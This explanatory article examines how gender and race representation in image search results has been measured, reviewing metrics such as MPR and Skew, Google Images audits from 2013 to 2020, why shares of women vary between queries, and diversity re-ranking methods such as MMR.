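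In the film example, MPR is 0 for gender alone and for race alone. A statistic that combines them might assign +1 to Black men and white women and −1 to Black women and white men. Its average is 1 for the recommendations and 0 in a population where all four groups are equal in size, so MPR is 1. Whether MPR detects a missing combination therefore depends on which statistics the researcher includes. Oesterling and colleagues' selection method brought each gender to exactly 50% of the UTKFace results and each racial group to exactly 20%. The combined groups should each have had 10%, but they ranged from 7.0% for Asian women to 13.0% for Asian men. Such differences are expected when the statistics add up separate attributes without combining them.

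Including every combination of attributes soon becomes impossible. In *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) point out that 27 attributes can produce more than 7 billion combined groups. Chance becomes a problem with far fewer groups. On a random page of 50 images from ten equally common groups, each group's count would typically differ from the expected five by about two, and the largest of the ten differences would usually be bigger. Because MPR reports the largest difference, it rises as researchers add groups, even if the ranking is fair. Jung and colleagues recommend simpler sets of statistics when the sample is small.

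### Scores in recent papers

The choice of formula matters less when a score reaches its ideal value. According to *Facets of Fairness in Search and Recommendation* (2020), if the target is each group's share among the candidates, zero Skew is equivalent to statistical parity, which means the ranking selects all groups at the same rate. When Skew is not zero, the scores depend on the formula, the target and k.

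Readers could easily confuse the scores in two recent papers on removing bias from image-and-text models. Both papers test versions of CLIP on Flickr30K and use each gender's share of the image collection as the target. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, from November 2025, reports an average Skew@100 of 0.17 for one version of CLIP before any correction. Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, report an average MaxSkew@1000 of 0.20 for another. These similar figures measure different things, because the 2025 paper uses the largest Skew regardless of sign, while Lian and colleagues use the largest positive one.

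The ten-image list has seven men and three women. With a target of half, it scores 0.51 under the 2025 formula and 0.34 under the 2026 formula. If the collection were 65% men and that share were the target, the scores would fall to 0.15 and 0.07, and the second would look almost perfect. The same list can therefore get four different scores, depending on the formula and the target.

These scores also depend on k. As k approaches the size of the collection, the results include nearly every image, and Skew falls to zero however biased the ranking is. Most people look at far fewer than 1,000 results, so MaxSkew@1000 can be low even when the first page shows only men.

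The 2025 paper uses the name "Skew" for two different scores. For AI-generated images, it means the share of the more common gender among ten images, averaged over occupations. The ten-image list would score 70% on this score, and an even split would score 50%. A generator that chose the gender in each image by coin flip would average about 62%, because ten flips usually don't split evenly.

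## How far from balance have real search engines been?

Four audits have compared Google's image results for many occupations with the US workforce. In all four, women's share of the pictures was below their share of the jobs, by 3 to 8 percentage points on average. Many individual results pages differed from the workforce by much more than these averages. The researchers ran their searches between 2013 and 2020, so the figures describe earlier versions of Google.

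### 2013: a small shortfall and a possible exaggeration

Kay and colleagues tested the image search results for their 45 occupations for two patterns. One was a general shortage of women, whatever the job. The other was exaggeration, where if men hold 75% of a job's positions, they make up more than 75% of the people shown.

They looked for both with a regression on the log-odds of women in the results, which are zero at 50% women and negative below that. If p is the share of women on the page and x is their share of the job, the model is

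ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b(x − 0.5)

For an evenly split job, the last term is zero, so the prediction depends only on a. Kay and colleagues estimated a at −0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.45 to −0.07. They report this as about 45% women in the image results, with an interval of 38.9% to 48.2%. However, −0.26 converts to 43.5%, so the estimated shortfall is about 6.5 points, not five.

The exaggeration depends on b. The formula plotted against x is an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. If b were 6, a value chosen only for illustration, a job with 20% women would get a results page with 11% women, and a job with 80% women would get one with 82%. The exaggeration and the general shortage of women both lower the share in the male-dominated job, but they nearly cancel out in the female-dominated one. Kay and colleagues describe this pattern in the 2013 results.

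The statistical support for the S-shape is weak. Kay and colleagues compared their S-shaped model with what they treat as the model without stereotyping, which uses the log-odds of x instead of x. The S-shaped model fitted somewhat better, but a Vuong test, which checks whether one model is closer to the data than another, gave z = 1.55 and a one-sided p of 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Without a prediction about which model would fit better, the test would be two-sided and p would be 0.12.

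Another limitation of the comparison is that the rival model can exaggerate too. With a slope of 1.5 and no general shortage of women, it also predicts a results page with 11% women for a job with 20% women. The test therefore compares two curve shapes more than it compares exaggeration with no exaggeration. The evidence for a general shortage of women is stronger, because its confidence interval excludes zero and the rival model gave a similar estimate.

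### 2018: large gaps in a few jobs

Lam and colleagues searched for 105 jobs between July 7 and September 13, 2018, and compared more than 10,000 images with labour statistics for 2017. Women were 40% of the people in the images and 46% of the people in the jobs. They were underrepresented in the results for 57% of the jobs and overrepresented for 42%. In the results for pharmacists, the share of women was the same as in the profession.

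Individual pages had errors larger than the six-point gap, in both directions, and only 16% of pages showed women within five points of their actual share of the job. In the ten jobs with the biggest shortfalls, women's share of the images averaged 33 points below their share of the workforce. The average shortfall was 12 points in the other 50 jobs where women were underrepresented in the images. Those ten jobs therefore account for more than a third of the total shortfall.

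Part of the six-point gap may come from how the two averages weight jobs. Lam and colleagues describe the 46% as women's share of everyone employed in the 105 jobs. If they calculated it that way, an occupation with three million workers counts a hundred times as much as one with 30,000. The two occupations count about equally in the image average, because each contributes roughly 100 pictures.

Women also appeared later than men, with the first woman at position 3.7 on average and the first man at position 2.0. The results for "head cook" slightly overrepresented women, but a man was in first place and the first woman was in fifth. For "engineering technician", the first woman was in eleventh place.

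These averages are weaker evidence about ranking than they seem, because a few pages with hardly any women are enough to raise the average position of the first woman. Suppose every page is in random order, and half of the pages have 15% women and the other half 65%, which averages 40%. The first woman would then be at position 3.9 on average and the first man at 2.0, almost exactly the published figures. Lam and colleagues have better evidence. They compared the average positions of all the images of women and men, and the images of women tended to be lower in the results whatever the job's actual gender mix.

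Their most surprising result is that one gender made up at least 80% of the people shown on only 21% of the pages, but at least 80% of the workers in 38% of the jobs. The kind of exaggeration Kay and colleagues describe should instead produce more one-sided pages than one-sided jobs. On the illustrative curve above, for example, every job with less than 31% women gets a page with less than 20% women.

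The teams' counting methods probably explain some of the conflict, because each method shifts the result toward what that team found. Kay and colleagues left out mixed pictures, which makes a page look more one-sided. Lam and colleagues counted faces, and their classifier made errors, both of which make a page look more mixed.

In 2018, Google's image results underrepresented women in some jobs and overrepresented them in others. Women were 23% of announcers but 12% of the people on the announcer page, which is consistent with Google exaggerating the job's gender imbalance. Women were overrepresented on the machinist page, although classifier errors could account for that. Together, the two audits don't settle whether Google exaggerated the gender mix of jobs.

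### The same jobs in other countries

Lam and colleagues also translated the names of the 100 largest US occupations into 12 languages and set Google's search options for 18 countries. They kept the 20 occupations that returned enough relevant images in most of the languages, which gave 30,236 images.

Jobs ranked similarly across countries by their share of women. Housekeepers, nurses and customer service representatives had the highest shares on average, and CEOs, clergy and professors had the lowest. Women made up 84% of the people in the Japanese results for nurses and 80% in the British results, but only 19% in the Hindi results for professors and 22% in the German results.

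The first woman in the CEO results appeared at about position 16 on average, and the first man at about position 2. In the US results for "chief executive", 10% of the pictures showed women. If 100 pictures with that share of women were in random order, the first woman would appear at about position 9 on average. The results in other countries must often have had even fewer women, or had them lower on the page.

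Grammar may have contributed. In languages with separate masculine and feminine job titles, the researchers searched for the masculine form wherever it also serves as the general one, such as the Spanish "cocinero" (cook). A search engine that matches words to captions could return more men for "cocinero" than for the English "cook", which is used for both men and women.

### 2019: more women in male-dominated jobs

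As Celis and Keswani found, women's share of the results for their 96 occupations rose from 37% to 45% between 2013 and December 2019, and the anti-stereotypical share from about 21% to 30%. Together these averages show where the change happened. Men were the majority in 52 of the 96 occupations and women in the other 44. The anti-stereotypical share counts women in the first group and men in the second, so if both figures are averages over occupations, two equations give the share of women in each group:

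| Occupations | Women in results, 2013 | Women in results, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 52 male-dominated | about 11% | about 27% |
| 44 female-dominated | about 67% | about 66% |

Nearly all of the increase was in male-dominated jobs, where women's share more than doubled. The pages for female-dominated jobs barely changed, and men remained about a third of the people shown. If women had gained eight points on every page, the anti-stereotypical share would have risen by less than one point, because in jobs like nursing the anti-stereotypical group is men, whose share would have fallen.

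The gender imbalance was greater among dark-skinned people. Of all the images, 27% showed fair-skinned men, 21% fair-skinned women, 6% dark-skinned men and 3% dark-skinned women. The rest lacked a label for gender, skin tone or both. Women made up about 44% of the fair-skinned people but about a third of the dark-skinned people.

In 35 of the 96 occupations, the top 100 images included no dark-skinned person of the minority gender, meaning women in male-dominated jobs and men in female-dominated ones. Such people made up about 5% of the fully labelled images in the top 50. If that rate also held for the fully labelled images in the top 100, each occupation would have about three such images on average. If they were equally likely to appear in every occupation, only about five occupations would have none by chance. So these images were concentrated in certain occupations.

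Fair-skinned people of the expected gender were the largest group on almost every page. Their share of the images didn't seem to depend on how many Black people worked in the occupation.

### 2020: two more audits and a much larger one

In *An Image of Society*, Metaxa and colleagues compared image search results with the 2020 workforce. The results showed 42% women for an occupation with 50% women, and 16% people of color for an occupation with 22%, which they give as the proportion in the US workforce. Women were underrepresented by eight percentage points and people of color by six, but the shortfall was proportionally larger for people of color, whose share of the results was 73% of their share of the occupation, compared with 84% for women.

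Metaxa and colleagues also compared their gender data with Kay and colleagues' and found little improvement. Their figure for an evenly split job, 42%, is within two points of the 43.5% that the 2013 model implies. Celis and Keswani found an eight-point rise, but in the average over all jobs. These findings could both be true if Google added women mainly to the pages for male-dominated jobs, which would raise the average but hardly change the prediction for an evenly split job.

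Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, used far more queries than any earlier study. They searched for all 3,495 words for kinds of people in WordNet, a database of English, including occupations and general roles such as "neighbour" and "friend". In August 2020 they collected Google's top 100 images for each word, using servers in New York and new accounts with no search history. Three people classified the gender of each face.

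Each word has a score from −1, where every face is a woman's, to 1, where every face is a man's, so a score of s means that the share of men is (1 + s) / 2. The 2,986 words in the main analysis averaged 0.14, or 57% men, and 62% of the words leaned male.

In this audit, 685 occupations could be matched to US labour statistics for 2019. On average, women made up 42.5% of the people in the images and 46% of the workforce, which correspond to scores of 0.15 and 0.08. This gap of 3.5 points is the smallest of the four audits. It is also the best supported, because it rests on the most occupations and on human labels. Results collected from Amsterdam, Bangalore, Frankfurt, Singapore and Toronto showed the same pattern. Women were more underrepresented when software classified the faces, so an audit that relies on a classifier, as the one in 2018 did, may overstate the gap.

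Guilbeault and colleagues also report that the male lean was more than four times as strong in Google's images as in news text, at 0.14 against 0.03, but the two scores measure different things. The image score is a share of faces. The text score is based on how close each word is to words such as "he" and "she" in a language model, rescaled so that the most female word scores −1 and the most male word 1, so a text score of 0.03 doesn't mean 51.5% men. Images still leaned more male than text when the text scores were rescaled in other ways, but the size of the ratio depends on the scale. The comparison with the workforce avoids this problem because both of its figures are shares of people.

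A separate panel of 2,500 people rated which gender they expected for each word, on the same scale from −1 to 1. Google's images were only 0.025 more male than these ratings on average, so their average was close to what Americans expected to see.

In a later paper on the same pictures, *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) measured the age difference between women and men, which a count of women cannot detect. They had the faces sorted into seven age bands, such as 18–24, 25–34 and 35–54, and found that women were on average 0.37 of a band younger than men. The bands differ in width, but among working-age adults this is roughly three to six years.

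The US workforce shows no such age gap overall. In sales jobs, women were older than men in every census year the researchers examined, while Google's pictures showed men as older. The researchers had to compare whole industries because the census figures they needed for single occupations don't exist. The age gap was only slightly larger in more prestigious occupations. Its correlation with the official prestige rating was 0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation. The paper appeared in October 2025, but its main Google images are from August 2020, so it doesn't update the earlier measurement.

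### Audits published since 2025

Nobody appears to have published a broad audit of occupations based on searches from 2025 or 2026, so the newest figures for a large set of jobs are more than six years old. Recent audits of Google Images have been about other subjects. *Invisible in Search?* (2025), for example, covers the top 50 results for "Holocaust victim" and "Holocaust victims", collected from 35 locations in the local languages.

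*Campaigning through the lens of Google* (2025) is closer to the occupation audits because it has a firm benchmark, the share of women on the electoral lists. The researchers searched for candidates before the Swiss federal elections of 2023. Women were 42.5% of the names on the lists, but 38.7% of the people pictured in the first round of searches and 39.1% in the second. This gap of three to four points is similar to the gap for occupations in 2020. The gap varied by search, and voters who searched specifically for women saw as many men as women.

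*Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists*, from February 2026, found that women made up 36% of the eye doctors shown by search engines, more than their share of the profession in the United States (27%) or Canada (29%). The study suggests that institutions may promote diversity in the pictures they publish. A single occupation can't show a trend, though, since women were already overrepresented on 42% of the pages in 2018.

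The largest recent collection, by Guilbeault and Desikan, has no workforce benchmark. The researchers searched for general words to test whether abstract words return more men than concrete ones. About a tenth of the words returned no faces, and the main analysis counts these as zero percent male, the same as a page of only women. The link between abstract words and male faces remained when the researchers left those words out. Still, the collection's 67.3% male faces can't be compared with the 57% from 2020 to show that Google got worse.

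Researchers have also applied the occupation design to AI image generators. *Newer Is Not Fairer* compares 100 generated images for each of 20 occupations with the US workforce. In four versions of Stable Diffusion, women's share of the images averaged 20 to 31 percentage points below their share of the workforce. These gaps are several times larger than any of the average gaps in image search, though the 20 occupations aren't the ones the search audits used.

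### Why the averages don't form a time series

From earliest to latest, the audits found 45%, 40%, 45%, 42% and 42.5% women. They measured different things, so the figures don't show that women's share fell, recovered and fell again.

| Searches | Audit | Women in results | Women in the jobs | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2013 | Kay and colleagues | 45% | 50% | Prediction for an evenly split job |
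| July–September 2018 | Lam and colleagues | 40% | 46% | All faces for 105 jobs |
| December 2019 | Celis and Keswani | 45% | not compared here | Images with a gender label, 96 jobs |
| 2020 | *An Image of Society* | 42% | 50% | Prediction for an evenly split job |
| August 2020 | Guilbeault and colleagues | 42.5% | 46% | Average over 685 jobs |

Two figures for Google in 2013 measure different things. Kay and colleagues' 45% is the predicted share of women in the results for a job that is half women. Celis and Keswani's 37% is the actual share of women in the older set of pictures. The eight-point gap between them is as large as the gap between the 2013 and 2019 figures in Celis and Keswani's comparison.

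The choice of jobs also affects the average. A list with more construction trades will show fewer women than a list with more health care jobs, even if Google treats every job identically. Comparing the share of women in each job's images with their share of its workforce removes some of this effect, but not all, because the gap between the two varies so much from job to job. In 2018, dropping the ten jobs with the largest gaps would have changed the average considerably.

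Celis and Keswani come closest to repeating Kay and colleagues' study, because they used the same 96 job titles in both years. But the two teams labelled people differently, and their papers describe the older data differently. Kay and colleagues describe labelling the top 100 images for each job, whereas Celis and Keswani describe a top 400 with a tenth of the images labelled. Women's share of the image results for male-dominated jobs rose from about 11% to 27%. That rise is probably too large to come from these differences alone, but its exact size is uncertain.

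Even a perfect repeat of an audit would show results for the queries researchers chose, not what people usually see. Gleason and colleagues point out that audits since 2013 have mostly relied on hand-picked searches in narrow categories such as occupations. An average over a list of jobs gives a rarely searched title as much weight as "nurse" or "doctor".

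## Why does the share of women vary between queries?

Celis and Keswani's figures from December 2019 imply that women were about 27% of the people in Google's results for male-dominated jobs and about 66% for female-dominated ones. The obvious reason for the difference is who holds these jobs, but the share also depends on which pictures exist, the wording of the query, the search engine, the country and the date. Chance also affects the share, because a page holds a limited number of pictures.

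### What chance alone would produce

Even if an engine filled every page at random from a huge pool, half of women and half of men, the pages would still differ. If p is the share of women in the pool and k is the number of pictures on the page, the standard deviation of the share across pages is

√(p(1 − p) / k)

For an even pool and ten pictures, that is √(0.25 / 10) = 0.16, or 16 percentage points.

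| Pictures on the page | Standard deviation, pool 50% women | Number of women on at least 95% of pages, pool 50% women | Standard deviation, pool 10% women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 2 to 8 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 18 to 32 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 40 to 60 | 0.03 |

A single top 10 with three women is weak evidence of a skew, while a top 100 with 30 women is four standard deviations below an even split.

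The differences between real pages are much larger than this. In Celis and Keswani's data, fair-skinned people of the minority gender averaged 24% of Google's top 50, with a standard deviation of 21 points across the 96 occupations. About 57% of the images had both a gender and a skin-tone label, which leaves roughly 28 usable images per page. Random draws of 28 images would give a standard deviation of 8 points. Chance would therefore account for about a seventh of the variance (0.08² / 0.21²), and differences between the queries would account for the rest.

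Random drawing is only a baseline for comparison, because search engines rank pictures and the top ones often resemble each other. Suppose a page of 100 results comes from 20 photo shoots, each with five pictures of the same model. The page then contains only 20 independent draws, and the standard deviation of the share of women rises from 0.05 to 0.11. If an engine alternated women and men, the standard deviation would be zero. Repeated searches also return many of the same pictures, whereas a random draw would produce a new page every time.

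### Who holds the job and who gets photographed

The gender make-up of an occupation has a large effect on the share of women in its image results. If every page had exactly the average share for its group, 27% or 66%, the standard deviation across the 96 occupations would still be 19 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about six points on pages with 60 labelled pictures. In 2013, Kay and colleagues had already found that the share of women in image results followed their share of the workforce, possibly in exaggerated form.

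Parliaments provide a better test than jobs of whether image results reflect the actual share of women, because official records show exactly how many members are women. Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2026), in *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women’s Algorithmic Underrepresentation*, searched Google Images for 84 parliamentary chambers in 56 countries in August 2023, with queries such as "senate person". Chambers with a higher share of women tended to have a higher share of women in their image results. The correlation was 0.38 for lower or single chambers and 0.57 for upper ones, so the actual membership accounted for about 14% and 32% of the variation in results. Compared with the membership, women were significantly underrepresented in the results for 20 chambers and significantly overrepresented for 21. The results for the other chambers did not differ significantly from the membership.

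The researchers repeated the searches for 20 chambers in March 2024. Each additional percentage point of women in a chamber went with only half a point more in its image results. At that rate, the share of women in the results would be only 20 points higher for a chamber with 50% women than for one with 10%. Classifier errors could weaken the relationship, but probably not by this much. Rohrbach and colleagues cite tests in which their software recognised 95% of women and 99% of men, and errors of that size would reduce the slope only from 1 to about 0.94. A more likely explanation is that a search for a parliament also returns images of officials, visitors and former members.

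The share of women in a parliament or profession can affect image search results only through the pictures that people take and publish. Results further down the list give a rough idea of which pictures exist. In *Competent Men and Warm Women*, Otterbacher, Bates and Clough (2017) requested 1,000 images for "person" from Bing in each of four English-speaking markets (the UK, the US, India and South Africa). The gap between men and women was largest near the top and shrank further down. At its smallest, 42% of the photographs showed men or boys and 18% women or girls, so women and girls made up 30% of the photographs with a gender label.

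If Bing's ranking had no connection with gender, the gap would be about the same at every depth, so the ranking made the top of the list more male. But the imbalance was still large after 1,000 images, which suggests that the supply of pictures was also lopsided. (Bing had already chosen those 1,000 from a larger index, so they are an imperfect guide to the pool.)

### Queries that no ranking can balance

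In a research collection, researchers can see which images are available for each query. Celis and Keswani also tested their methods on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs labeled with facial attributes, which they used as queries. Every image tagged "mustache" shows a man, so the correct results for that query include no women, and any method that adds women has to add images without the tag.

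Women make up 65% of the images tagged "smiling", which leaves plenty of men for a page with equal numbers of men and women. Yet the 50 images that scored highest for "smiling" all showed women. Drawing 50 of the tagged images at random would produce an all-women page less than once in a billion tries. This imbalance comes from the scoring, so re-ranking can fix it, unlike the imbalance on the "mustache" page, which comes from the pool of images.

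Queries like "mustache" also limit the average result any method can achieve. If two queries out of ten have one-sided pools, the highest possible average anti-stereotypical share is 40%, even with an even split on the other eight. A study that includes such queries should report this limit, since 40% would otherwise look like a failure of the method.

Pictures of female plumbers are scarce, but anyone can take more of them. Some queries leave no room for balance, such as "Taylor Swift" and "fall outfits women", two examples given by Gleason and colleagues.

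### Adding a country to a job title

Google's image results for "CEO" became less male after a study by Kay and colleagues drew attention to them. In 2022 Feng and Shah, in *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?*, asked whether the improvement held when the query changed slightly. Their illustrations show almost no women in the results for "CEO United States" and none in those for "CEO UK".

They then tested ten occupations, including biologist, cook, nurse and truck driver, with and without "United States" after the job title. They collected up to 200 images per query from Google, Baidu in China, Naver in South Korea and Yandex in Russia, for a total of more than 18,000. Software labelled the gender of the people shown, but crowd workers did this for queries where the software found faces in fewer than half of the images.

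According to the University of Washington, the share of women in results for "CEO" matched current workforce statistics, but adding "United States" to the query reduced the number of women. Adding the country changed the results on all four engines, most clearly in the top 50. The synonyms "CEO" and "chief executive officer" also returned noticeably different shares of women, although the difference shrank as Feng and Shah counted more images.

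Their bias score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the gender split on the page and the split in the workforce, averaged over every cut-off from the first image to the last. For Google queries with "United States" added, it ranged from 0.04 for engineers to 0.19 for software developers, and CEOs scored 0.17. If women held 28% of the jobs in an occupation, a page with 8% women at every cut-off would score about 0.17. A page with 57% women at every cut-off would score about the same, because the score doesn't distinguish too few women from too many. The paper gives these scores only for queries with a country, so they don't show how much adding the country changed each page.

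Feng and Shah conclude that search engines had fixed individual queries without fixing the underlying problem. That is plausible, but the difference could also come from the kinds of pictures each query returns. A plain search for "CEO" may return many stock photographs, while adding a country may bring up more news pictures of real executives at large companies, where women are much rarer than among chief executives in general. The engine could then treat both queries the same way and still return fewer women for the longer one. Comparing the kinds of pictures on the two pages would help to tell these explanations apart.

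Chance alone can also produce a sizable difference between two result pages. If images were drawn at random from an evenly balanced pool, the difference in the share of women between two sets of top 50 results would have a standard deviation of ten percentage points. A ten-point drop for one job on one engine would therefore be weak evidence, and any conclusion has to be based on the pattern across jobs and engines.

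### Trait words

Adjectives can also change the results. In a study of Bing, Otterbacher and colleagues put 68 words for character traits in front of "person", as in "intelligent person". The words came from psychological research that sorts traits into warmth, such as "caring", and competence, such as "assertive". Software tagged the photographs, and the researchers grouped the words by the proportions of women and men in the results. The table shows the traits that fell into the same group in all four markets. The last column includes only photographs that the software labeled as showing a single gender.

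| Group | Examples | Photographs of women | Photographs of men | Women among those labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly men | ambitious, intelligent, rational | 19% | 38% | 33% |
| Neutral | able, caring, friendly | 19% | 23% | 45% |
| Mostly women | emotional, sensitive, warm | 37% | 23% | 62% |

The researchers formed the groups from the gender proportions, so the groups were bound to differ. The evidence for a stereotype lies in which words ended up in which group. Many words fit the expected pattern of competent men and warm women, but some did not. "Caring" and "affectionate" were neutral, "self-confident" returned more women, and "lazy" and "gullible" returned more men.

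Ulloa, Richter and colleagues (2022), in *Representativeness and face-ism*, tested one of these words, "intelligent", under much tighter controls. In March 2021 they had 240 automated browsers enter the same queries at the same time from Ohio, northern California and London, using Google, Bing, Baidu and Yandex. The browsers cleared their history before each search and repeated the procedure five days later. The study found that women were underrepresented in the results for gender-neutral queries. In their review of earlier work, Gleason and colleagues report that men were overrepresented for "intelligent" on Google, Yandex and Baidu. They don't list Bing, although "intelligent" was one of the male-leaning words in Otterbacher and colleagues' study of that engine. The same adjective can evidently have different effects on different engines or at different times.

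### Country, language and date

The same engine also returns different images in different countries. In Otterbacher and colleagues' data, most pairs of markets typically shared seven of the top 10 images for a trait. The other three can change the share of women by up to 30 percentage points. Of the 68 traits, 27 changed group between markets. "Creative", "dominant" and "energetic" returned more women in the US and India but more men in the UK and South Africa.

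Those searches were all in English. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) also varied the language in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*. They translated "person" into each country's main language, searched Google through a local internet address, and counted the women and men in the first 100 images. They chose "person" because it has the same form for women and men, even in languages where a word like "doctor" has separate female and male forms. Searches worked in 37 countries in August 2021 and in 52 that November.

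Countries with more gender inequality, as measured by the World Economic Forum's Global Gender Gap Index, had more men in their results. In November, men were about 90% of the people shown in Hungary and Turkey, about half in Iceland and Finland, and about 30% in Belgium. The correlation with inequality was 0.47 in the first round and 0.50 in the second, so inequality accounted for about a quarter of the variation.

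Vlasceanu and Amodio describe this as societal inequality appearing in an algorithm's output. But a correlation between countries can't establish the cause. Unequal countries may also differ in wealth, in how many local photographs are online, and in how people use the word for "person". Each search also changed both the language and the location, so it's unclear which one mattered. Results for languages with and without gendered nouns did not differ significantly in either round, but the study included so few countries that it could have missed a moderate difference.

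Jobs still ranked similarly by share of women across countries in Lam and colleagues' searches. The occupation can therefore determine which result pages show a higher share of women than others, while the country or language raises or lowers the share on all of them.

Results also change over time. Vlasceanu and Amodio had data from both August and November for 30 countries. The correlation between the two rounds was 0.60, so the August results predicted only 36% of the variation in the November results. Different research assistants coded the two rounds, so some of the change may come from labelling. Either way, one search on one day is an unreliable measure of a country, which probably makes the link with inequality look weaker than it is.

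Results for the same query can differ even between searches made at the same time. Rohrbach and colleagues ran each query in 2024 with 20 automated users at each of 11 locations, and report substantial random variation between them. Women were underrepresented overall, relative to an even split, across locations and users. However, an audit that loads each page only once can't separate this random variation from real differences between queries.

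### What people actually search for

All of these studies used queries that researchers had made up. Gleason and colleagues started from real ones. Between August and December 2020, a browser extension recorded the image searches of 643 US residents from a survey panel, which yielded 54,070 different queries. The researchers ran all of them on Google and Bing in August 2022 and narrowed them down in four steps:

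| Queries kept | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| All | 54,070 |
| At least a quarter of the images include people | 21,539 |
| No named person or other named entity | 4,387 |
| Safe for work | 3,728 |
| Passed manual review | 1,481 |

The manual review removed the remaining named entities and queries that already specified a gender, race or ethnicity. This left 1,481 open-ended queries about people, meaning queries that didn't determine who should appear in the results. They made up about 3% of the total. Over 30% concerned fashion. Art, children and sports each accounted for 5–10%, and every other category for less than 5%.

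Crowd workers labelled people in the top 15 results for 220 of these queries. Google and Bing both showed slightly more women than men, but the difference from an even split was within the margin of error. Imbalances in skin tone and age were much clearer. About two thirds of the images showed people with one of the three lightest skin tones on a ten-tone scale, and more than 80% showed people who looked 40 or younger. Women were overrepresented among people aged 10 to 30, and men among people aged 30 to 70.

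The even gender split is an average over result pages with very different shares of women. The table shows the categories with the lowest and highest shares. The last column gives an estimate of the standard deviation between queries, calculated from the width of the interval and the number of queries.

| Category | Queries labelled | Women, 95% interval for the average | Spread between queries |
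|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 18 | 19–48% | about 29 points |
| Medicine | 18 | 45–75% | about 30 points |
| Fashion | 20 | 46–83% | about 40 points |
| Tourism | 7 | 38–94% | about 30 points |

Random draws of 15 pictures would give a spread of 13 percentage points, or 18 if only eight of the pictures showed a face. The fashion queries varied far more than that. They included "tuxedo", which presumably returned mostly men, while queries for other clothes would return mostly women. Gleason and colleagues write that sports and fashion conform to gender stereotypes. Their test doesn't establish this, because no category differed significantly from 50.4%, the share of women in the US population, after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

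Audits built on job titles therefore cover a small part of what people search for, and their results may not apply to the rest. For example, a shortage of women in pictures of chief executives is weak evidence about the results for "fall outfits". Fashion searches have no workforce share to serve as a benchmark, so an auditor would have to use half or the pool share. An even split could also be a poor goal for some of these searches, because someone who types "fall outfits" probably wants clothes they could wear. Gleason and colleagues found that people were more likely to include a word for gender, race or ethnicity when they refined a query than when they first searched.

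The near-even average also does not describe what a typical searcher sees. The researchers labelled at most 20 queries per category, so fashion made up 9% of the labelled queries but more than 30% of the real ones. If the true share of women in fashion results is near the middle of its interval, about 65%, weighting fashion by its real share of queries would raise the overall share of women. The safe-for-work filter removed 659 queries, and the sample counts each different query once, however many people searched for it.

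## Does choosing dissimilar images balance gender?

Search results dominated by one gender are often repetitive too. If the top results for "CEO" are ten similar portraits of men in suits, a rule that avoids repetition might bring in some women without anyone labelling gender. Two re-ranking methods, maximal marginal relevance and determinant-based selection, use such a rule.

### Maximal marginal relevance

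Carbonell and Goldstein designed maximal marginal relevance (MMR) for text in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries* (1998). *Summarization*, Goldstein and Carbonell's longer paper on the method, describes a reporter who searches a news archive for airline disasters and gets more than 30 articles in a row about one crash. Every article is relevant, but the later ones mostly repeat the earlier ones.

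MMR gives each candidate a score that rewards relevance and penalises repetition. For images,

score = λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × greatest similarity to an image already picked

The procedure is a loop:

1. Pick the most relevant image. Nothing is on the page yet, so there is no penalty.
2. For each remaining image, find its greatest similarity to any image on the page.
3. Compute the scores and pick the image with the highest one.
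4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the page has k images.

The penalty uses the greatest similarity because one near-copy is enough to make an image redundant. An image with a similarity of 0.95 to one picture on the page and 0.10 to nine others has an average similarity below 0.2, so using the average would hide the repetition.

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls the trade-off between relevance and variety. At 1, MMR returns the ordinary relevance ranking, and at 0 it selects only for variety among the retrieved items. Goldstein and Carbonell suggest starting near 0.3 to explore a topic, then searching again near 0.7 to focus on part of it. In their example search about Brazil's foreign debt, two copies of the same article ranked eighth and ninth by relevance alone. With λ at 0.7, one copy rose to sixth and the other fell to 19th out of 20.

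MMR is clearly good at removing duplicates, but removing duplicates doesn't necessarily add women. Suppose image A, a man in an office, is already on the page, λ is 0.5, and three candidates remain:

| Candidate | Relevance | Similarity to A | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, a man in the same office | 0.93 | 0.95 | −0.01 |
| C, a man outdoors | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.275 |
| D, a woman in an office | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.04 |

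MMR picks C second, so the first two images both show men. Changing λ doesn't put the woman second, because MMR picks C when λ is below about 0.89 and B when it is above.

With a different embedding that put D's similarity to A at 0.20, D would score 0.34 and win. D beats C whenever that similarity is below 0.33. The result depends on whether the embedding places images that differ in gender further apart than images that differ in scenery.

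### What counts as a difference

Older systems measured differences that had little to do with people. In *Visual Diversification of Image Search Results*, van Leuken, Garcia and colleagues (2009) grouped image results by six features that describe colour, edges and texture, and showed one image from each group. For the query "jaguar", this separated black cats from patterned ones and cars at a show from cars in the street. By the same features, photos of a woman and a man in dark suits against the same grey wall would probably look nearly identical, while photos of one man against a red wall and a blue wall would look different.

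Spreading results along one property can also fail to spread them along another. In *Generic and Spatial Approaches to Image Search Results Diversification*, Paramita, Tang and Sanderson tested this on 20,000 captioned photographs. When they grouped results by title and description, the top results covered fewer of the intended subtopics than the ordinary ranking did. For 22 geographical queries, they also grouped results by location, and the top results then covered noticeably more places.

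Modern embeddings capture gender along with clothing, pose, lighting, background and many other features. Suppose an embedding recorded 20 yes-or-no features, one of them gender, and similarity was the proportion of features that matched. If each feature were equally likely to be yes or no, a woman and a man would be 5 percentage points less similar on average than two people of the same gender. Chance matches on the other 19 features would typically move the similarity by about 11 points. MMR would then slightly favor the gender missing from the page, but the other features would usually determine which image it chose.

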